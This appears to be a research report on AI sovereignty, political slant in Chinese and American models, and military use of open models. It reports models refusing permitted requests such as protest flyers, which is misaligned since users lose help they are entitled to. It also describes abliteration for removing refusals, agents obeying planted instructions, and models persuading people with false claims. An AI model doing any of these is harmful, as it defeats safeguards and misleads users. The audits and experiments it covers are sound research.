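Malaysia came closest to a complete Chinese package in 2025, when it announced a "sovereign" AI system consisting of DeepSeek on Huawei chips. It retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The episode supports Sharma's point about bundling, but it is stronger evidence of Washington's influence over Malaysia.

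The comparison is also weaker for software than for radio masts. A government can copy a model for free, and Sharma accepts that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days rather than years. Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow", since a ministry can still switch by retraining on an American model next quarter. Dependence would deepen if governments accumulated fine-tuned models, tools and trained engineers around one Chinese model family faster than they could move them to another, or if developers in Southeast Asia stopped building on a mix of base models.

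### Two loops

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* describes a slower route to dependence. In the first loop, developers around the world adopt Chinese open models, improve them and share the results, which attracts more developers. In the second, Chinese factories and robots use small models adapted from these shared ones, and the data they generate help to train better models. American chip controls barely affect the second loop, because small models need much less computing power. If Chinese models became everyone's starting point, China would shape the architecture, data formats and security of AI systems in other countries.

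But a ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers adds little to either loop. Its records stay on those servers, and other developers cannot build on its improvements unless it publishes them. The factory loop could work just as well without foreign users. The two loops may explain why the next Chinese model will be good, and therefore tempting, but not why a ministry could not choose a different one.

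*Two Loops* also claims that China has a long record of using open technology to make other countries dependent, and refers to an appendix for proof. Most of the projects listed there, such as Red Flag Linux and the code-sharing site Gitee, were meant to free China from foreign software, which is different from making other countries depend on Chinese software. The commission is more cautious about finished products. It cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that American services received 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025, and says that success with open models has not yet clearly won China a larger share of the applications market.

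### Who gets paid, and what it costs to leave

Governments spend most of their AI money on data centres and access to computing power, not models. Such projects made up 80% of the new entries in the CNAS index in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects in that index, and it had a 92% share in a separate index of national language models (Einstein, 2026, *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index*). More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects that CNAS tracks have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company.

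Training a model from scratch does not end a government's dependence on American suppliers. A group led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, from scratch using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. CNAS concludes that a government that builds its own data centre to avoid depending on American cloud companies will just depend on another American supplier instead.

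Governments depend heavily on paid suppliers, but free models do not seem to have caused much of that dependence. Governments buy Nvidia chips whether they run Llama, Qwen or a model of their own. Google's Gemma, an American model, comes closest to being a free model that brings in cloud business. Ukraine uses Google's cloud to train on Gemma, and Kyivstar bears the costs.

Switching costs are harder to document. Singapore's change of base model shows that a well-staffed programme can manage it. In Ukraine, InternetUA describes the national collection of texts as the project's main challenge. Those texts would be just as useful with Mistral or Qwen, and the expert committee could stay, but Ukraine would have to repeat the training and the tokenizer work, then test every service that used the old model. This suggests that the most laborious part of a national model, the text collection, is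 also the easiest to reuse. Switching would be much harder for a small ministry that had hired a contractor to fine-tune a model and had kept neither the data nor anyone who understood the work.

A more convincing reason for dependence is that governments need the next version of a model. Chavez notes that Alibaba has hinted at publishing less, and the Chinese government is considering controls on the most advanced models. How much a government would suffer without new versions depends on what it uses the model for. If Alibaba stopped publishing, a Thai agency could keep sorting documents with its current Qwen model for years. It would fall behind much sooner in programming or cyber defence, where each generation brings large improvements.

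Some governments avoid the problem by training their own models. The index lists 21 such projects, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, and CNAS attributes this to fear of being cut off. The models are far behind the best, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama 4 models. The Tony Blair Institute considers training from scratch a poor use of public money for most countries, because such models become outdated within months and still need foreign chips. It would rather governments paid for people who can adapt any model, which would also make it easier to leave a supplier.

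### The withdrawal of June 2026

Users of closed models can lose access much more suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June. The Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Its order applied only to foreign nationals and came after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and switched the models off for Americans too (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Access returned on 1 July.

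People abroad paid more attention to the order than to the danger that had prompted it. Researchers from Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the reaction with other experts on 17 June. Their report, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, says that foreigners worried mainly about an American "kill switch" and that the episode strengthened the case for national control of AI. This was an early impression, formed while the models were still offline.

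Ukraine's response is better documented. Kyslyi said in July that the order had confirmed AI sovereignty was "a necessity", and that the government would favour models it could run itself. However, Ukraine had chosen Gemma months earlier, so the order reinforced an existing policy. Ukraine also didn't drop Gemini at once, although Google is an American company subject to the same export controls as Anthropic.

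The CNAS index cannot yet show whether other governments changed course after the order, because its data end in June, soon after the order was issued. Governments started 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, compared with 51 in the previous half-year. The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the index's release in April and its August update, but most of that increase must have causes other than the order.

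Few governments are likely to give up closed models. The Stanford and Carnegie researchers expect governments to use open or domestic models where these are good enough, and to seek guaranteed access to the best closed models for a few demanding jobs. The United States could offer this in return for commitments on safety. But many governments would doubt that it would keep its promise, and a country with nothing that the United States badly wants would have little means of enforcing the deal.

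## Whether models carry their makers' politics, and whether users are swayed: audits and experiments

A government choosing between Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen would want to know whether Qwen's answers favour Beijing, and whether those answers would change its citizens' minds. Researchers have often audited models by putting the same questions to several of them and scoring the answers. They have tested retrained models much less often, and hardly anyone has measured how a Chinese model affects its users' opinions.

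### Chinese models on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

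When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%, and GPT-4o never refused.

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but they may not notice that an answer is false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, though Baichuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may simply come from gaps in training data, since models also produce false statements about people their data barely covers.

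Chinese developers also train on different text and serve different customers, which might explain the gap without censorship. To check this, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English. Refusals fell, but the difference between Chinese and American models remained much larger than the difference between languages. Chinese models were also far less likely to refuse 30 milder questions about topics that anyone can look up on Baidu's censored search engine.

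Both results are consistent with deliberate restriction, which Chinese rules have required since August 2023. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before those rules and refused least, although its university origins might also explain that. They caution that they have not proved that regulation caused the refusals.

These figures don't describe everyday use, because most of the questions were chosen for their sensitivity. DeepSeek's 36% rate is for questions about dissidents, protests and similar topics. The restrictions can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

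In September 2025 CAISI, a US government testing centre within the standards institute NIST, measured how often three DeepSeek models and four American ones repeated Beijing's claims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The absolute rates sound less alarming. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1's answers agreed with such claims 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

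The measure also counts only Beijing's narratives, so a model that repeated everything Washington said could get a perfect score. The commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a reason to want independent tests as well.

Language made an even bigger difference in CAISI's next political test, which was of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek, so the two models' scores are not comparable. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with the most propaganda in simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), less in traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and almost none in English.

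Since then, CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 that contain no political test. The American government is therefore publishing less about the politics of Chinese models while warning about them.

Averages can also miss subtler kinds of slant. In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for answers that play down criticism or steer readers towards official sources. Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen massacre freely but followed the Party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. The newer Qwen3 aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang when they asked in English, but cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when they asked in Thai and Hindi. So a government can't assume that a model that behaves well in one language will do so in another.

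Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this guidance. They asked each question only about three times and judged the answers by reading them. Their work is good evidence that soft propaganda exists, but not of how common it is. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the report.

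In these audits, the models' slant is strongest on a few subjects that Beijing cares about. This slant is narrower than the "techno-authoritarian values" cited in the argument for American releases, but it extends to China's image abroad.

### American and European models under the same tests

Models from other countries have slants too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues had a range of popular models describe politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. Judgements of the same person varied with the region the model came from and the language it was using.

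American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, so switching between them can change the politics of the answers. Chinese models differed according to whether they were aimed at users in China or abroad. The labels "American values" and "Chinese values" are therefore crude.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes closest to testing American and Chinese models by the same standard. In March 2026 the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in five places that actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

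On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. The board sent all its requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

The models varied widely around the average. The table shows how many times the American models refused, out of five requests for a flyer against each leader (Osmonbekov, 2026, in *Fortune*).

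| Model | Weights | Refused: Xi Jinping | Refused: King of Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | closed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Claude and Llama wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. Five attempts is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a complete reversal. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* names DeepSeek's models, along with Claude and Llama, as the source of the overall gap. On this test, a Thai dissident who downloaded Llama, Meta's American open model, would have got no help writing a flyer against the king.

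The refusals do not show that the models sympathise with these governments. When the board asked for opinions, the models were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of free countries. They usually cited the danger or the law when they advised against protesting in a restrictive country. Their developers may have trained them to avoid legal trouble, and that training may also have affected their answers to users whom the law does not cover. The board could not establish the cause, and it warns that a model's own explanation of a refusal is unreliable.

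European models have had much less scrutiny. Neither the Oversight Board nor Pan and Xu tested one, and CAISI's political comparisons covered only Chinese and American models. These audits provide no evidence that a Mistral model is politically safer, however plausible that may seem.

### How state media gets into everyone's models

A model can also pick up propaganda its developer never intended to include. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this from training data to answers in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for long stretches of wording shared with Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts or with articles from an official app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas.

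About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the copied text.

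OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included the material.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original data. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripts added something beyond the general tone of Chinese writing. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answers denied that China was an autocracy,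 although the original model's had called it one.

Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, without knowing which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to Beijing 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time when the question was not about China. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a false claim about democracy.

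The pattern extended well beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less free the press was, the more favourably models tended to describe the government in the national language compared with English. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiment with Llama. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used a classifier designed to recognise sanitised Chinese text and found signs of censorship in every model tested.

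In a 2026 repeat of the *Nature* paper's tests by the same team, every current model tested still gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In a comparison of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. So Chinese state media affects American models too, but a Chinese developer's model still leans further toward Beijing. Older findings that DeepSeek's English answers were nearly free of propaganda are therefore risky to rely on.

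This matters particularly for governments that build models for small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. A developer with so little other text may have trouble leaving it out. Ukraine's national collection of texts may therefore help it control its model's politics as well as improve the model's language.

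### Censorship in the weights and in the app

A Chinese company's own chatbot is controlled both by training, which shapes the model's weights, and by separate software that can block a question or delete an answer. In one case Pan and Xu observed, Ernie Bot told a user to change the subject and then erased the conversation. A download contains only the weights, so an organisation that runs the model on its own servers does not get that software.

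Running DeepSeek's models outside its own app does not remove all the censorship. The Oversight Board accessed the models it tested through American cloud services and switched off the extra content filters, yet DeepSeek's models still helped to produce the gap in refusals. R1's censorship came partly from DeepSeek's app, which many early users assumed was the only source, and partly from the model's training.

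In one comparison, Moonshot's chatbot gave more balanced answers than its downloadable model. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to Kimi K2 Thinking on Hugging Face, without internet access, and to the chatbot on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web. The downloadable model kept close to Chinese government narratives on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The chatbot gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and showed a refusal.

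Web search probably explains why the chatbot did better, though Colville and colleagues say this needs more research. If they are right, a ministry could improve a downloaded model without changing its weights by connecting it to good sources. But the improvement would depend on the sources. Even with search, the chatbot consistently recommended a study tour of Xinjiang run by universities, one of which had worked with the regional government on international publicity.

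This account of the Kimi weights seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the same model was relatively uncensored in English, but the two tests probably measured different things. CAISI averaged agreement over a large set of talking points, while Colville and colleagues chose a few sensitive subjects and examined the answers for tone and omissions. A model can repeat few official claims word for word and still omit most criticism of them.

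### What retraining removes

The best-known attempt to remove Chinese censorship from a model is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. It then collected some 40,000 prompts on those subjects, in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. In *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), the company reported that R1 1776 answered its test questions freely and reasoned about as well as the original.

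Those results show that a company can remove refusals without ruining the model. They are weaker evidence that Perplexity removed every slant, because it chose the subjects, did the training and ran the test. Someone who trains a model to discuss Tiananmen might not think to check its recommendations for a cultural exchange in Xinjiang.

Other developers use a cheaper method called abliteration. They compare a model's internal activity when it refuses a question with its activity when it answers, find the pattern linked to refusing, and remove that pattern from the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people can use this method to remove safety refusals from open models. It also works on political refusals. But abliteration makes a model answer more readily without teaching it anything new, so a model that learned the official story will repeat it more readily.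 Colville and colleagues report that abliterated versions of DeepSeek still showed official guidance in their answers.

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose may leave even more of the slant in place. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 with 100 million yen in grants from Japan's economy ministry. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. In one answer, the model said that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support China's official position.

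The wording of a question also affected the answer. The researchers asked the model, which Japan's economy ministry had helped fund, about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The answer acknowledged Japan's control. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer described the islands as Chinese territory since ancient times. Colville and colleagues found similar patterns in models that Californian and German companies had built on DeepSeek. They blame the cost of thorough retraining, which gives developers a reason to fix only what their customers will notice.

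Distillation may carry over less of a model's censorship. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to see whether it would pick up DeepSeek's censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the two models' answers to a question about Uyghur detention camps. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence the camps existed, while CTGT's model said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

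CTGT tested for censorship with 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. Models from four American laboratories judged the answers. The censorship did not carry over to the distilled model, probably because a distilled model keeps much of its earlier training, whereas a fine-tuned Qwen starts with all of Alibaba's. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish the cause. It also sells distilled models, though not ones made using Chinese models.

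On this evidence, Inkling, which drew partly on Kimi K2.5, is less likely to share Moonshot's politics than Abeja's model is to share Alibaba's. Settling the question requires testing the finished model in the languages its users speak, not just knowing which models it was built from.

Any government can retrain an open model to add its own censorship, just as Perplexity retrained one to remove Beijing's. Colville and colleagues refer to cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local versions of Chinese models censored human rights content or promoted a narrower idea of rights.

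### Worse code for Tibet?

A political slant might also affect work unrelated to politics. In *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment on the published weights of DeepSeek's R1. The model's code had serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the requests contained no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2% when the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

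R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in its visible reasoning before refusing. The researchers ran the weights themselves, so DeepSeek's app cannot have caused the refusals.

The increase in flaws is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. A saboteur would presumably want flaws that appear reliably and are hard to notice, and most of the code for Tibet had no serious flaw. CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the Party line had taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this had accidentally worsened the code it wrote when those names came up. In other research, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way has also changed its behaviour on other tasks.

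The cause may also be more ordinary, such as a lack of good examples of software for Tibetan organisations in the training data, or unusual details in a request that distract the model. The experiment tested many sensitive terms, and the Tibetan figure was among the largest increases, so chance probably exaggerates it. NIST also reported security problems in R1 that were unrelated to Tibet. AI agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. GLM-5.2 withstood all the publicly known attacks of this kind that CAISI tried, so not all Chinese models share this weakness.

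Someone could test these explanations by running the same requests on DeepSeek's published base model, which has not had the later training in how to respond to users. If the extra flaws appeared only after that training, CrowdStrike's explanation would be much more plausible. Running the requests on R1 1776 would show whether removing the political refusals also removed the extra flaws.

### Do slanted answers change people's minds?

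In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a slanted model changes people's opinions. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States to talk to a chatbot with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, then compared their opinions afterwards.

In one task, people gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as a wildlife law from 1900, before and after talking to a chatbot. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. People who had talked to a biased chatbot moved towards its side in both tasks, even when they belonged to the other party. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

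This experiment matches the worry about Chinese models fairly closely, because the chatbot gave biased answers that users had not asked for. But the researchers chose subjects on which most people had no firm view, and they measured the effect immediately. They also instructed the chatbot to adopt a strongly partisan outlook, a much heavier slant than most audits find in ordinary models.

In an earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The models leaned towards Joe Biden although they had not been told to persuade anyone. About 20% of Donald Trump's supporters reduced their support for him, though for some the change may have been tiny. The result suggests that a model's ordinary political leanings can affect people who discuss politics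 with it.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, covering nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Here the researchers told the models to persuade. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference.

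A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in their views.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models persuaded mainly by packing their answers with information, some of it false. Extra training made a small open-weight Llama about as persuasive as a much larger closed model, so a group that wanted to persuade people would not need the best model. This finding matters more for deliberate propaganda campaigns than for people who use an unmodified Qwen for everyday tasks.

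These experiments are about domestic politics in Britain and America. The closest evidence on attitudes to China does not involve AI. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2024) showed people in 19 countries real messages from the Chinese and American governments. After seeing the Chinese messages, 54% preferred China's political model to the American one, compared with 16% of those who saw neither country's messages.

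This surprisingly large effect shows that Beijing's case can appeal to foreigners when somebody presents it well. But the Chinese messages were polished advertisements for growth and competent government, whereas Chinese models more often refuse a question or leave something out. A user who learns nothing about Liu Xiaobo loses some knowledge but does not hear an argument for one-party rule. Pan and Xu think the loss is greatest for people who know little about politics and ask a model for basic facts, since informed users often ask about Tiananmen just to test it.

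The experiments also expose people to much more political conversation with AI than they would have in ordinary life. Every participant discussed politics, often with a model that was trying to persuade them. Most people ask AI for help with work, homework or recipes, and according to CAISI's figures, Kimi K2 Thinking seldom repeated the Party's line in English even when asked directly about a subject sensitive to Beijing. But the experiments measured only one or two conversations, while someone may use the same assistant every day for years. Nobody knows whether small effects add up over that time or fade as people read other things.

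There seems to be no experiment in which people were assigned a Chinese or a non-Chinese model for everyday use and then asked about China. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by giving several thousand people in Kenya or Indonesia free access to the same assistant, running on Qwen for some, Llama for others and a retrained Qwen for the rest. After six months, they could test what each group knew about Xinjiang and Taiwan, and whether its opinion of the Chinese government had changed. If they told half of each group which country their model came from, they could also separate the effect of the answers from gratitude for a free product.

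## How armed forces, security services and propagandists use open models

Armies and security services seldom say which models they use. Outsiders have to rely on research papers, purchase notices and security companies' reports, which differ a lot in what they can prove. A paper shows that somebody tried an idea, and a purchase notice shows that a military unit wanted to buy a system, which it may never have received. Only a few cases show an open model being used in a real operation, and most of those involve propaganda or hacking rather than weapons. In nearly all the known cases, the user could have got similar help from another model.

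### Llama in Chinese military research

ChatBIT, a model built on Llama, alarmed Congress in 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science and two universities had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence and answer military questions. The researchers hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, so ChatBIT counts only as a system described in a paper.

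There is little evidence that ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama, worked well. The researchers added about 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean". *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on BLEU and ROUGE. These scores measure how far a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a model could do well just by picking up military vocabulary. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but an analyst could find that information on the laboratory's website.

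ChatBIT may not have come from an open release. Both accounts call the base model Llama 2 but date it to early 2023, before Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung also says Meta trained it on one trillion tokens, which fits the original Llama. Meta had offered that model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked soon afterwards. If ChatBIT used the original, it is an example of what happens when a restricted model leaks.

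Chinese companies published open models of about the same size later in 2023, so Llama probably saved the researchers some months. Llama also had drawbacks for them, since its training data included little Chinese text and hardly any military material.

Cheung found several more papers of this kind. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while a second system made the rapid adjustments. The combination scored about 25% to 31% higher. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco used Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises. These papers show that Chinese military engineers found Llama convenient in 2023 and 2024, but not that it gave the army anything a Chinese model could not have supplied soon afterwards.

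### What the Chinese army asks its suppliers for

Purchase notices are better evidence of demand, and those since 2025 that name a model mostly name a Chinese one. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices from a six-month period that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on the army's purchasing site, which posts around 25,000 a day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, according to CTech's *China’s next-generation weapons*.

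The notices in the table come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The latter summarises records that two committees of the US House of Representatives examined.

| Date | What the army wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, with local adaptation | GLM (Zhipu) |
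| March 2025 | A training range for cyber operations | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 (request for comments) | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
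| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 2026 | A training range for cyber operations | DeepSeek |

All of these are requests. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the army has adopted. The army asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in both of its notices for cyber ranges, which were sixteen months apart. It may have wanted a second range, or it may never have got the first.

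A few cases go beyond a request. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and drives itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour in support of combat troops. Reuters could not establish how widely China had deployed such systems. An engineer who had worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said that year that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. This is direct evidence of use, though only in a design office.

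Claims about performance deserve more suspicion. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and speed does not show whether the assessments were good. Cheung and Lau cite complaints from some Chinese military experts about unstable outputs, over-aggressive choices of targets and tests with too few samples. One group of army experts said R1 is too big for small drones and the "more compact" V3 would suit them better. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two have the same number of parameters, so these experts either meant a smaller derivative or had not worked much with the models.

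The army would almost certainly have had these models even if DeepSeek had kept them closed, because the Chinese government could have arranged private access with a Chinese company. The House committees also report, with "moderate confidence", that the army's cyber intelligence unit has a channel to Zhipu. They base this on several visits that people associated with the unit made to the company's Beijing headquarters, but they do not say what the visitors discussed.

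Publishing models matters more to the army's suppliers. Cheung and Lau found that private companies, not state-owned ones, had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a firm from a coal-mining region that sells servers with Huawei chips. Such contractors can build on a leading model without negotiating with its developer, which gives the army more bidders to choose from.

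The table may also include an American release under a Chinese name. DeepSeek's well-known 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The laboratory that asked for H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" therefore probably wanted to run a Llama derivative. It had an alternative, though, since it also asked for Qwen in the same notice.

### Help from American models that nobody published

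Chinese military researchers have used American AI models even though those models are closed. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which describe distillation. In one from 2025, researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so they could run it entirely inside military networks.

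American models probably helped less than the number of papers suggests. Two of the examples involve shrinking image-recognition models to fit on drones and other equipment, which does not require an American model, and GPT-3.5 was old by 2025. Still, the paper from Beijing documents a substitute for downloading a model. The unit could not download GPT-3.5, and OpenAI would not have knowingly served a military unit, but the unit got what it needed from the model's answers. The review does not show a military unit reproducing one of the best American models this way.

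### Police and surveillance

The Chinese police also use DeepSeek, but mostly in trials. Cheung and Lau describe pilot projects in which it combines case files, writes incident reports and advises officers on patrol. Other projects connect it to video surveillance that analyses faces, vehicles and crowds. DeepSeek's best-known models handle only text, so other software probably does the recognition, as it did in China long before 2025. A language model adds the ability to search and summarise the results, and the police could use any of several Chinese models for this.

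Earlier police projects considered using Llama. Cheung cites a study by police in Yueqing, a city in eastern China, on using language models for reports and for prioritizing incidents. Like the ChatBIT paper, the study discusses possible uses. Chinese models soon handled Chinese better than Llama did.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* argues that Chinese regulation has made the DeepSeek model a good tool for "public opinion guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's term for bringing the public into line with state policy. That advantage doesn't depend on open weights, because the same rules apply to closed Chinese chatbots.

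People in China have also used closed American models to develop monitoring and censorship tools. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that people in China had used ChatGPT to work on the code of a surveillance tool, apparently built on Llama, that was meant to report on protests in the West. OpenAI could not confirm that the tool had been used. It knew about the project only because the developers used ChatGPT, and the tool might never have become public if they had used a model on their own machines instead.

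### Propaganda and hacking

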